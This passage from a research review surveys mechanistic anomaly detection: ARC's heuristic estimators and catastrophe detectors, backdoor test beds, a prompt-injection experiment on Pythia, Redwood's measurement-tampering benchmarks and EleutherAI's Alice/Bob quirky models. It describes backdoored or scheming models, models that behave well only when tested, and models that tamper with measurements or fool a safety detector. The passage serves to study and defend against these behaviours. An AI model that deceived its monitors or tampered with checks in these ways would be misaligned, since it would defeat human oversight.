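| How it uses wings and tail fins | 90 | 99.5% | 7 | 97 |

The list is no better than having no explanation. The account of the wings is much better, but adding the tail fins raises the total. A search can therefore minimise the total and stop adding detail when more would raise it.

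It also suggests an anomaly score. If the wing explanation assigns a picture with wings a 99% chance of the label "airplane", that label carries almost no surprise. If it assigns the frog with the patch a 2% chance of the same label, the label carries 5.6 bits of surprise. There is no language for writing down explanations of real networks, so their bits cannot be counted.

The Alignment Research Center approached the problem from another side in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a follow-up to the 2022 paper. Its main principle is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. In the example with the wings and tail fins, the first estimate was 1%. If the estimator would already have expected a new argument to raise this to 3% on average, it should have said 3% in the first place. As a formula, for old arguments $\pi$ and new arguments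 $\pi'$,

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \pi, \pi') \mid \pi\big) = G(Y \mid \pi).$$

A related condition is that the errors should be uncorrelated with the estimates. This is useful for MAD because the variance of an output then divides neatly into an explained part and an unexplained part. Take the earlier example $f = a + b$, where $a$ has variance 1 and $b$ has variance 0.0001, and suppose the explanation covers only $a$. The estimate for each input is then $a$ and the error is $b$, so

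$$\underbrace{1.0001}_{\text{variance of } f} = \underbrace{1}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{0.0001}_{\text{unexplained}}.$$

On the anomalous input from that example, with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 4.8$, the same explanation predicts 0.2 but the output is 5. A MAD detector would flag this large gap. So an estimator of this kind could be fitted to a whole dataset and then applied to one input, as ARC's plan had always required.

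But this again describes only what a good estimator would do, and it can be hard to tell whether a particular estimator meets these conditions. The paper also considers a requirement that is easier to check, that errors average to zero over a set of problems, and finds obstacles to meeting it in both test problems it examines.

### Estimating the chance of a rare disaster

Meanwhile, ARC started work on a second use for explanations, *low probability estimation*, which means estimating how often a model would do something too rare to appear in testing. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Running the model on today's inputs would not reveal the change in behavior, but analyzing its internals might.

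Wilson Wu and Hilton tried several methods on language models with one to four layers. One of them, quadratic logit decomposition, directly applies the presumption of independence. It runs the model on $n$ inputs, splits each final activation vector into two parts, and treats the parts as independent. It then combines each first part with each second part to make $n^2$ artificial samples. If a rare output needs unusual values in both parts, some of the artificial samples may have both even though none of the real ones did.

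This did better than plain sampling but worse than *importance sampling* methods, which don't look inside the model. These methods search for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then correct for having chosen them. The result is discouraging for a research programme based on the value of looking inside, although Hilton still considered that approach more promising. Inputs that make a model misbehave are hard to find by searching if the trigger is well hidden.

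ARC then moved to simpler networks and a more precise target, for reasons that Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) explain in *Competing with sampling*. ARC had wanted to produce estimates by deduction but had no benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough. Now it would compare each method with the obvious alternative of running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

The motivation is a plan for making a model safe. A *catastrophe detector* $C$, perhaps built from several other AI systems, inspects the model's outputs and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Training then reduces the probability of a catastrophe, while a second process searches for the kinds of input most likely to cause one. If catastrophes are rare, estimating that probability would take far too many samples.

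Knowledge of the structure can help enormously. Suppose $C$ returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and someone who understands the model can tell that they are independent. If each holds once in a million cases, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Finding this out directly by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. Real networks will rarely split into separate conditions this easily. Neyman and colleagues expect explanations of real networks to be as large as the networks, and possibly as incomprehensible to people.

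### The matching sampling principle

Their conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that an estimator with a suitable explanation can always do at least as well as sampling in the same time. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$. It receives a context $c$ and a random input $x$, and the aim is to estimate its average output over $x$. If $\pi$ is the explanation and the estimator has as much time as $N$ runs of the network would take, its estimate $G$ should satisfy

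$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, N) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error from sampling $N$ inputs. The explanation $\pi$ must also be at most about as long as the list of weights. Without the context, $\pi$ could simply contain the average output. With many possible contexts, there are too many answers to write down, so $\pi$ has to contain something more generally useful.

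The estimator must also be *mechanistic*. This condition connects the principle to MAD, and it is another version of the difference between deduction and induction. Suppose a network takes $n$ binary digits as input, and the estimator's initial guess for the average output is 0. It then checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator is allowed to add only the hundred cases it has checked, giving $100/2^n$, unless the explanation supplies a reason why the other inputs should behave the same way. The estimator is therefore useless until someone finds that reason. ARC wants this restriction because it is looking for the reason, not just the right number.

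Mike Winer of ARC states the rule as never assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The rule applies to parts of the network as well as to the whole, so seeing two units vary together on a hundred inputs doesn't justify assuming that they always do. If a model behaves well only when it is being tested, passing the tests would not count as evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. Winer admits that "explanation" still has no clear definition, so the rule isn't fully formal either.

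The argument for this claim is that a surprising average must have a cause. If a logic circuit seems like it should output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time, and the gap is larger than chance would allow, some connection between its gates must be responsible, and the explanation can describe that connection. If the gap instead results from a limited number of effectively random cases, the estimator can use its time to check those.

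The history of mathematics gives this faith in explanations some support. In Christiano and colleagues' paper, assuming independence leads to the conclusion that $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers, but it has none. The assumption fails because an identity links large solutions to smaller ones, and mathematicians found that identity centuries before they proved the general result, Fermat's Last Theorem. Christiano and colleagues estimate that most well-studied numerical patterns now have an adequate explanation, even where there is no proof. It is unclear whether the patterns that training produces in a huge network can be explained as readily.

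### Networks with random weights

The clearest success so far concerns *multilayer perceptrons*, the simplest standard type of neural network, in which every unit in a layer feeds into every unit in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights over normally distributed random inputs. They used cumulant propagation, the method ARC had called inadequate in 2022. They did not use an explanation of the networks, because random weights have no learned structure to explain.

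The basic recipe failed at first because its approximations left an error in the variance of each unit that didn't shrink as the network got wider. The same approximations add little error to the covariance between two different units, which is small in a wide network, but the variance of a single unit isn't small. Wu and colleagues therefore separated out the terms in which a unit appears more than once and calculated them more accurately. With this change, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the network's width and $K$ is the highest order of cumulant they track.

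In networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, their best methods had around 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The researchers also proved that for any fixed depth, their method outperforms sampling once the network is wide enough, at least when the activation functions are polynomials and the answer needs to be fairly precise. In a very wide network, it needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling.

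The difference was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it output 1 only when a value exceeded 3, which made the average output a small probability. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities near two in a million with a typical error below 30%. That many samples will usually not include a single such event. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were about a hundred times smaller than that.

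These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time is smaller because the current program spends most of its time on steps that account for little of the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to solve this.

They also trained a small network to imitate a larger random one using only these estimates. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's weights were no longer random once training began.

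The main limitation for MAD is that a random network contains no wing detector and no planted response to a patch, so an anomaly detector has nothing to tell apart yet. The result shows that one can calculate an average from the weights better than by experiment, which many people would have doubted, but only where the correct explanation is that the network has no special structure.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made some progress beyond this. Neyman and colleagues report work on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and the second is trained. They don't expect cumulant propagation to work on these networks, because it ignores high-order cumulants, which training can make the largest. In their approach, the explanation instead gives a compressed description of the function the network has learned. The remaining calculation was still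 unfinished in late 2025. ARC has also launched a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its methods for random networks.

### Watching the network learn

If trained networks need an explanation, someone has to find it. It might seem natural to wait until training is finished and then study the weights. ARC has come to think that this can't work in general, for a reason that comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing practical beyond what one could learn by running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no amount of analysis would uncover its reasons. (Scrambling also plays a part in ARC's theorems on backdoors.)

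But the structure enters the weights in small steps during training, so ARC wants to record it as it appears. In what Neyman and colleagues call the "train and explain" version of their principle, a second procedure runs alongside training, with access to every step, and builds an explanation as the network develops. This procedure may take about as long as training. Doubling the cost of training would be expensive, but they call it a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

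Watching training can also reveal things that aren't visible in the finished network, even without scrambling. For example, a training procedure might try a huge number of random networks and keep the one with the highest average output. That network is a lucky draw, and its weights may contain no explanation of why its average is so high. Someone who saw the selection would know to expect a high value.

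The hope for safety is that whatever the model learns also goes into the explanation. If a model worked out a dangerous plan based on chemistry that no human knows, the estimate of catastrophic risk would draw on that chemistry too. According to Winer, ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be some sort of compressed description of how to produce the network, but ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. Winer says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

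Real inputs raise a further difficulty because analysing a chatbot's weights cannot reveal how often people ask it for help with homework. Researchers have to measure that from data. ARC accepts sampling as a way to learn about the inputs but insists on deduction for the model, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its examiners, while nothing has optimised people's homework questions to do that. This distinction seems reasonable, though an attacker who planted poisoned data would violate the assumption about inputs.

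### What remained of MAD in 2026

None of this work on averages detects an anomaly. In the plan for avoiding catastrophes, MAD has a narrower job, which is to deal with a model clever enough to fool the catastrophe detector. Neyman and colleagues sketch it in a footnote. First, one makes $C$ robust enough that the model can fool it only by deliberately trying to. Then one explains why $C$ normally reports no catastrophe. Let $A(x)$ be 1 when $C$ reports none for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. Training would then minimise

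$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\, A(x)\}\big],$$

so the model would be penalised both for visible catastrophes and for outputs that look safe for the wrong reason. Everything difficult is hidden in $A$, and the false alarms discussed earlier would return as penalties for harmless novelty.

By June 2026, when Winer wrote an overview of ARC's programme, MAD was an optional part of it and mostly set aside. Winer thinks a working version would fix both deceptive models and models that exploit flaws in how people score them. But Winer writes, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work," and adds that nobody else at ARC seems able to either. In mid-November, the overview was still the newest post on ARC's blog.

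Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, is more hopeful about the programme as a whole. *Returning to ARC* separates two bets. The first, which Christiano considers very likely to be true, is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. The second, which Christiano gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was, so that if training can produce a network, a similar search can explain it. Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete.

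Christiano still expects explanations to help people train models on the causes of good results rather than the appearance of good results, which was the purpose of MAD. But there may not be much time. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if development doesn't slow down. According to the post about returning to ARC, if the technical bet is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

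## 2023 to 2024: the first test beds

Experimenters could test detectors without first defining "explanation", by using cases where the cause of an output was already clear. ARC's 2022 post on MAD lists several such tests. Christiano thought they were better research targets than working on ELK directly, because existing models pose hard anomaly detection problems but no hard instances of ELK.

### Backdoors, stories and toy worlds

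The simplest test is a planted backdoor. Researchers train a model to do a task on clean data and also to output large numbers on inputs that contain a trigger. The detector gets the clean data and must recognise new inputs on which the output is large because of the trigger. Scoring is easy because the researchers know where they put the trigger, and even tiny models can learn a backdoor. The test is harder if the defender must commit to a detection method before an attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor. If defenders could reliably win this harder version, Christiano would take it as meaningful evidence that people can distinguish mechanisms inside a model.

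Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition for finding backdoors, receive a model and have to work out whether it has a backdoor without seeing an attack. A MAD detector is instead given the attack, such as the frog with the patch, and only has to recognise it, which Christiano expected to be radically easier.

Backdoors are artificial, so Christiano also proposed testing detectors on behaviour that ordinary language models already produce for two different reasons. For example, a character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model thinks the character doesn't know it. A detector fitted to cases where the model doesn't know the answer should flag cases where only the character doesn't know it. A model may also agree that at least one of two statements is true because it believes the first or because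 it believes the second. A benchmark of this kind was still on Jenner and colleagues' list of projects in 2024.

The remaining proposals are small simulated worlds, such as the Game of Life grid with its gliders and two sensors. Another is a grid with walls, rocks and a diamond on a pressure plate. Two cameras report only the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push things around for 200 steps before a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The robot can trap the robber, or it can arrange for diamond-coloured rocks to end up in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight on the plate. Christiano expected ELK to be fairly easy in these worlds, because the human simulator has no particular advantage and ordinary training would probably produce an honest reporter, but solving them by anomaly detection alone seemed harder.

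### Wrong answers on command

An early experiment came out of research on how language models form their predictions. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, built a tool that shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. For each layer $\ell$ they trained a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, which convert the activations $h_\ell$ into

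$$A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell,$$

a form that the model's final output step can read. The predictions from successive layers make up a trajectory, which normally settles smoothly on the final answer. Belrose and colleagues suspected that it would look different on anomalous inputs.

They tested this on Pythia 12B, a language model with 12 billion weights, using nine multiple-choice tasks. They ran each task with and without a *prompt injection*, an added message that told the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log probability of every possible answer at every layer and gave these numbers to standard outlier detectors, including the local outlier factor. They fitted these detectors only to prompts without the attack. As a baseline, they used a variant of the Mahalanobis distance on the activations of one middle layer.

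| Task | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | AUROC, trajectory with local outlier factor | AUROC, distance at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% | 49.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% | 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% | 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SciQ | 95.5% | 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Both methods also scored 1.00 on three other tasks. On the ninth, which is about the timing of events, the distance scored 1.00 and the trajectory 0.68. The trajectory did better only on ARC-Challenge, so following the prediction through the layers had little advantage over a plain distance.

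The low scores on SciQ may not be a failure of the detectors, because the model answered most of those questions correctly despite the attack. If it ignored the added message and answered in its usual way, there was no mechanistic anomaly to find, even though the input was unusual.

The high scores are hard to interpret because every anomalous prompt contained a strange extra message and no normal prompt did, so a detector of unusual inputs could have done just as well. The test set had no prompts with a harmless extra message, which would have helped show whether the scores reflected unusual reasoning or only unusual inputs.

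### A diamond in Python

Redwood Research built a larger test around ARC's example. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for detecting *measurement tampering*, which means making the measurements of an outcome look good when the outcome is not good. The best known dataset consists of short Python programs. In each program, a list represents a vault and initially contains a diamond object. A protector and then a robber act on the vault. Three print statements then measure the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness of any object in it, and whether the vault's description contains the word "Diamond".

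In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that it always reports the right shine and description. All three measurements look good even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*, as opposed to a *real positive*, where the measurements look good because the diamond is there.

The trusted programs use only 29 types of action, chosen so that the measurements never look good without the diamond. The untrusted programs add 76 more types, some of which allow tampering. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. Roger and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the measurements from the text of the program. They then tried to turn this predictor into a tampering detector using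 the measurements but not the truth about the diamond. A good detector gives real positives higher scores than fake ones.

Real positives in the untrusted data can look quite unlike anything in the trusted data, like the first airplane in snow, and the detector should still let them pass. Roger and colleagues describe this as a main difference from ordinary anomaly detection.

The other datasets follow the same pattern with different measurements.

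| Dataset | Measurements | Fake positive | Outcome of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python diamond | shine, hardness, description | the diamond is gone but all three look good | several methods work well |
| Generated stories | what an auditor would learn from a bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | an AI fakes its profits | best method clearly beats the baselines but is far from perfect |
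| Text properties | whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | other rewriting rules happen to add all three | best method beats the baselines by less |
| Function correctness | results of 5 to 10 test cases | a wrong program passes every test | no method beats the simplest baselines |

### Using measurements that disagree

Partial tampering leaves the measurements inconsistent, and the best method overall uses this. If the vault is shiny and hard but its description contains no diamond, something has probably interfered. Roger and colleagues trained a linear probe on the predictor's activations to separate programs with inconsistent measurements from trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise tampering that fooled all three measurements. ARC's later idea of deleting parts of a plan relies on the same observation.

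Another method trains a probe to separate trusted from untrusted programs, using only those with good measurements. The untrusted group contains both real and fake positives, but the fake ones may look more unusual and so get more extreme scores. A further method removes from the activations the direction that best indicates whether all the measurements look good, because real and fake positives share that property. It then trains a probe on the trusted data using the remaining information.

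*Exclusion fine-tuning* is closest to ARC's theory. It resembles the idea of using a camera and a pressure plate to point to the diamond as their common cause. Suppose the predictor computes whether the diamond is present, $D$, and a sign of tampering $t_i$ for each measurement. In a simplified version, it then predicts

$$m_i = D \text{ or } t_i, \qquad \text{all good} = D \text{ or } (t_1 \text{ and } t_2 \text{ and } t_3).$$

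Roger and colleagues kept training the predictor on the individual measurements for all programs, but left out the "all good" prediction for untrusted programs whose measurements all looked good. In the programs still used to train that prediction, "all good" is true exactly when the diamond is there. Training no longer reinforces the link from tampering to "all good", so that link may weaken while the link from $D$ remains. The "all good" output would then indicate whether the diamond is present.

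On the Python programs, the inconsistency probe had an AUROC of 0.93, the probe for strangeness 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues write in one place that four methods come close to a probe trained on the true labels, and in another that none does. They also showed how to choose a threshold without labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores of all the programs with good measurements. They aimed to let 5% of fake positives through, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

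Exclusion fine-tuning probably works for a different reason than the one that motivated it. When Roger and colleagues dropped the individual measurements from the training, the AUROC was 0.90, about the same as before, even though nothing then forced the model to keep computing the separate signs of tampering. The method also fails in principle if the predictor works out "all good" from its three individual predictions, because then the diamond has no direct link to "all good" that the method could preserve.

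It is also unclear how much the model understood about the programs. Replacing Python's keywords and symbols with random letters barely affected its predictions or the detection of tampering. Roger and colleagues take this as a hint that the model mostly used patterns in the data rather than its knowledge of Python.

In half of the benchmark's generated data, the diamond is still in the vault, but the actions would have made at least one measurement look good even without it. As with an airplane that has the patch, the answer is correct but may have been reached for the wrong reason. Roger and colleagues kept these programs for training but removed them from the evaluation, reasoning that a detector of missing diamonds and a detector of tampering would both remove the incentive to tamper. That is sensible if the goal is to protect diamonds, but the scores then provide little evidence of how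 a detector treats a correct answer reached by a suspicious route.

### Where the measurements did not help

Results on the generated stories were more mixed, with the inconsistency probe working best and exclusion fine-tuning doing poorly. A probe fitted only to trusted stories had an AUROC well below 0.5, so it tended to rate fake profits as more real than genuine ones. The trusted stories were written in simple language, and the untrusted ones included companies that made real money by hacking and forgery. Some feature that correlated with success in the trusted stories evidently correlated with tampering in the untrusted ones.

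The text and programming datasets lack the clue that made the inconsistency probe work. A program with an honest mistake often passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement between the tests isn't a sign of cheating. The model also had difficulty predicting the test results, with an AUROC of around 0.8, and a detector can't extract information that the predictor hasn't learned. Roger and colleagues weren't sure whether the poor results were due to their methods or the datasets.

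For some of the datasets, one could ask a good language model for the answer. GPT-4 supplied the "true" answers for the stories this way. Roger and colleagues used smaller models and avoided asking them directly because they had harder cases in mind, in which a model has information that no person has. In such a case, a model asked about the diamond might well answer with what people would believe.

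They also describe an imaginary assistant, Rob the Robot, to show what a better method would do. Rob understands how the predictor works on trusted data and can reason only by deduction. He follows the computation that leads to a good first measurement, then tries to predict the others. For a real positive, he recognises the step that normally represents the diamond and predicts that the other measurements will be good too. For a fake one, he finds an unfamiliar route to the first measurement and cannot predict the others. Building Rob would require the theory of explanation that ARC was still looking for. Without it, the experiments could use only rough substitutes. They also used fixed datasets, in which no AI was trying to evade the detector.

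### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 *quirky* models. Each quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follows a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob.

In the addition task, for instance, Bob raises the first digit of the true sum by one. Asked whether 54 + 31 = 95, Alice says no, because the sum is 85, and Bob says yes. Both reject 84. In a geography task, Bob decides whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere by checking whether it lies east of Greenwich. Bob's rules aren't simply the opposite of the truth, so he and Alice often agree.

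Mallen and Belrose treated Alice's easy questions as trusted, and built the detector in two steps:

1. At every layer, train a linear probe on Alice's easy questions to predict the correct answer.
2. Put the outputs of all these probes into one list per question, and measure the Mahalanobis distance of each new list from those for Alice's easy questions.

They then tested whether the detector could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Because both sets were hard, the detector could not score well just by detecting difficulty. "Easy" and "hard" meant the easiest and hardest quarters of each dataset. For addition problems, for example, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number.

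Logistic regression probes had an average AUROC of 0.94 across 11 datasets. This average excludes the city population dataset, because its easy questions all had the same answer. The five arithmetic datasets raised the average, with scores between 0.997 and 1. The other six averaged 0.88, including 0.98 for judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another and 0.78 for science questions.

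Another of their experiments suggests why this works. Probes trained on Alice's questions often still found the correct answer in the middle layers when Bob was in the prompt, while some probes on later layers tracked the model's output instead. The correct answer and the output usually match on Alice's questions, so the scores of middle and late probes should rise and fall together. On Bob's questions the scores can diverge, which is the same kind of anomaly as a picture with strong signs of wings and no tail.

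This explanation is incomplete, because a score of nearly 1 means the detector must also have flagged almost all the sums on which Alice and Bob agree. Perhaps the model reaches even the shared answers differently for Bob, which is what MAD should detect. But the detector may instead be responding to the name Bob, which appears in every anomalous prompt and no normal one. The name would have to affect the probes' outputs on each answer, since these are the detector's only input, but it could do so without changing how the model works out the answer.

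Mallen and Belrose also point out a practical problem that the AUROC doesn't capture. Users have to choose a threshold that accepts Alice's hard questions, but the detector is fitted only to easy ones. Alice's hard questions could all lie far from the trusted data and still score lower than Bob's, which would give a perfect AUROC.

Finally, the set-up assumes that the model answers the trusted questions honestly. A deceptive model might always use a dishonest mechanism that gives the right answer whenever people can check. Mallen and Belrose left that case to future work. Johnston and colleagues later tried more detectors on quirky models.

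### A common task and borrowed methods

By 2024 there were enough of these experiments to describe them in common terms. Jenner and colleagues define an MAD task as a model, a distribution of trusted inputs and a distribution of untrusted inputs to classify. The detector may also learn from untrusted examples, but without labels.

| Test | Trusted inputs | Untrusted inputs | Does the detector learn from untrusted inputs? |
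|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | ordinary prompts | prompts with and without the attack | no |
| Python diamond | programs with simple actions | programs with simple and complex actions | yes, in most methods |
| Quirky models | Alice's easy questions | Alice's and Bob's hard questions | no |

This definition relies on intuition for what counts as "anomalous". Jenner and colleagues hoped that a standard collection of examples would compensate until somebody found a more precise definition. In the meantime, they wanted to build harder benchmarks and better detectors step by step, as in most machine learning research. Some of that work had already begun. NAISS, which allocates supercomputer time to researchers in Sweden, lists a project by Viktor Rehnberg that started in October 2023 to develop an MAD benchmark called cupbearer.

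Researchers saw several established fields as sources of methods and tests. Backdoor research offers ready-made attacks and defences. One defence, ASSET, can be seen as similar to ARC's decision rule, because it looks for an account of normal behaviour that fits the trusted data but fails on the new input. Research on adversarial examples offers cases where a model misbehaves without being trained to, and these may resemble a scheming model more closely than backdoors do. Out-of-distribution detection offers distance and density measures that can serve as baselines.

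The fourth field, *learning from positive and unlabelled data*, trains classifiers with labelled examples of only one class plus an unlabelled mixture. Trusted inputs can play the part of the labelled class. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the untrusted inputs are anomalous, and the normal ones look just like the trusted ones. A classifier trained to tell untrusted from trusted inputs should then rank each input $x$ by

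$$\frac{p_{\text{untrusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p_{\text{anomalous}}(x)}{p_{\text{normal}}(x)}.$$

This ranks pictures in the same order as a classifier trained with real labels. If 10% of the untrusted pictures are anomalous and a certain patch is 50 times as common among them as among normal pictures, the patch is 0.9 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 times as common in the untrusted pictures as in the trusted ones. But if snow is six times as common in the untrusted pictures, the classifier gives snow a higher suspicion score than the patch. Redwood's probe for strangeness works on the same principle and has the same risk.

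Jenner and colleagues also warned that these fields have different standards of success. For example, continuing to train a model on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, because the model may forget the trigger. But it makes no sense against a model that behaves well in training and plans to turn on people later, because the trusted data are more of the same training.

A reader of their proposal suggested testing with adversarial prompts, strings of text that force a model to answer "170" to any sum. One could compare these with ordinary sums whose answer is 170. The output would be the same, but the computation would presumably differ. Two problems came up in the discussion. It is hard to know how far the unusual mechanism was responsible when the forced answer happens to be correct, and wrong answers may be much easier to detect.

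Jenner and colleagues acknowledged reasons not to do this research at all. Every benchmark needs cases where the experimenters know the truth, and these may all be poor models of cases where nobody does. Real problems may also come with extra information that a general MAD method ignores, such as failed attempts at tampering or a few known anomalies.

### Cases people can check and cases they can't

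A reader raised a more basic objection with Jenner. The model itself might be a human simulator, which has learned to predict what a person would believe. A search for the circuit that explains its behaviour on the trusted data would then find the one that simulates people. That circuit would still explain the output when a flawless photo covers the lens, so the detector would raise no alarm.

Jenner agreed this was a real difficulty and split the problem in two. In some situations, people can find out whether tampering happened with enough effort. They can then collect trusted data that cover nearly everything the model will encounter, and flag anything outside them. The detector doesn't have to generalise, so people have less need to know what it has learned. Jenner thought this could already help against rare but disastrous failures, such as a scheming model's first attempt to take over.

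In other situations no amount of effort is enough, and the detector has to learn from easy cases and still accept harder ones as normal. The method therefore needs something extra to generalise correctly. That could be interpretability, if researchers understood the circuit well enough to notice that it models people. It could also be ARC's idea of finding the common cause of several measurements. Jenner considered this more promising than hoping that ordinary training would produce an honest reporter, but was far from confident that it would work. Jenner named exclusion fine-tuning as a practical attempt at something similar. It worked on one of four datasets in Redwood's tests.

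## 2024 to 2025: harder tests on two language models

A detector could pass the first quirky-model test just by noticing the name Alice or Bob. EleutherAI addressed this weakness in a follow-up project, which it described in two blog posts. Johnston and colleagues published the full results in April 2025.

### Sixteen names of each kind

The new version has 16 "Alice-like" names, for which the model should answer correctly, and 16 "Bob-like" names, for which it should follow the faulty rule. The researchers fine-tuned the models on all 32 names but fitted the detectors to only four.

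| Data | Questions | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | easiest quarter | 4 Alice-like names |
| Test, normal | hardest quarter | the other 12 Alice-like names |
| Test, anomalous | hardest quarter | 12 Bob-like names |

All the test names are new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name is no longer a sign of an anomaly.

The new names remove the crudest shortcut, but the model still has to determine which group a name belongs to, and it presumably stores the result in its activations. A detector can take another shortcut by reacting to that result, even if the model answers in the usual way. For the image classifier, this would be like reacting whenever the network detects the patch, whether or not the patch affects the label.

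They did make the task harder. On Mistral 7B, the first model tested, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell or stayed the same on every dataset except modular addition, and it often fell a lot. EleutherAI also repeated Mallen and Belrose's original method, which uses probes trained to predict the model's answer. A good probe should ignore names, but the method did significantly worse on the new data, so the names had probably helped it before.

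EleutherAI held back a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check whether the results would carry over. It dropped two of the original 12 datasets because both models began to overfit before they had learned Bob's behaviour. Five of the remaining ten are arithmetic and use Bob's first-digit rule. The other five use these rules from Mallen and Belrose:

| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Does the city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
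| Hemisphere | Is the city in the Northern hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? |
| Sentiment | Is the review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of 2,000 positive words? |
| NLI (natural language inference) | Does one sentence imply another or contradict it? | Does the second sentence contain a word like "not" or "never"? |
| SciQ | Is this the right answer to the science question? | Does the answer appear in the accompanying passage? |

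### Estimating what each part contributes

The simplest detectors used the activations themselves. Others used estimates of how much each part of the model contributed to the answer, which is closer to ARC's idea of asking where an output came from.

The most direct way to measure a part's contribution is *activation patching*. It involves replacing that part's activation, running the rest of the model again, and seeing how the answer changes. Each part needs a new run, and these models have about a thousand *attention heads*, the parts that move information between positions in the text.

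*Attribution patching* estimates all these changes at once from the gradient, which shows how fast the output would change if each activation changed slightly. According to *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every part together. Let $M$ be the margin by which the model prefers "Yes" to "No". Replacing a head's activation $a$ with $a'$ then changes the margin by roughly

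$$\Delta M \approx (a' - a)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

In the basic version, EleutherAI used the head's average activation as the replacement.

Suppose one head has an activation of 2 and an average of 0.5, and the margin rises by 1.5 for each unit of its activation. Replacing the activation with its average has an estimated effect of (0.5 − 2) × 1.5 = −2.25. A second head has an activation of 9 and an average of 1, but its gradient is 0, so its estimated effect is 0. If both heads normally vary by similar amounts, a distance measured on activations makes the second head look far more suspicious, although it has no influence on the answer. Attribution gives it no weight, as ARC's approach would give no weight to a quantity that the output doesn't use.

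Each question gets a list of estimated effects for every layer. The detectors compare these lists with those for trusted questions, using the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor. Johnston and colleagues believe they were the first to use attribution patching for a task like this.

EleutherAI also tried a variant called *probe shift*, which uses a probe in a middle layer to predict the model's final answer. For each replacement in an earlier layer, the method compares the estimated effects on the probe and on the answer. If an input breaks the usual relationship between the two effects, the answer may depend on something that the probe didn't pick up in the trusted data.

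All these estimates assume that the model is linear near the current activation. If $M = a^2$ and the activation drops from 3 to 1, the margin changes by −8, but the gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimated change is 6 × (−2) = −12. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured such errors on several models, including the original Llama 3.1 8B. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error was about 20% of the range of true effects on two tasks and 53% on recalling facts.

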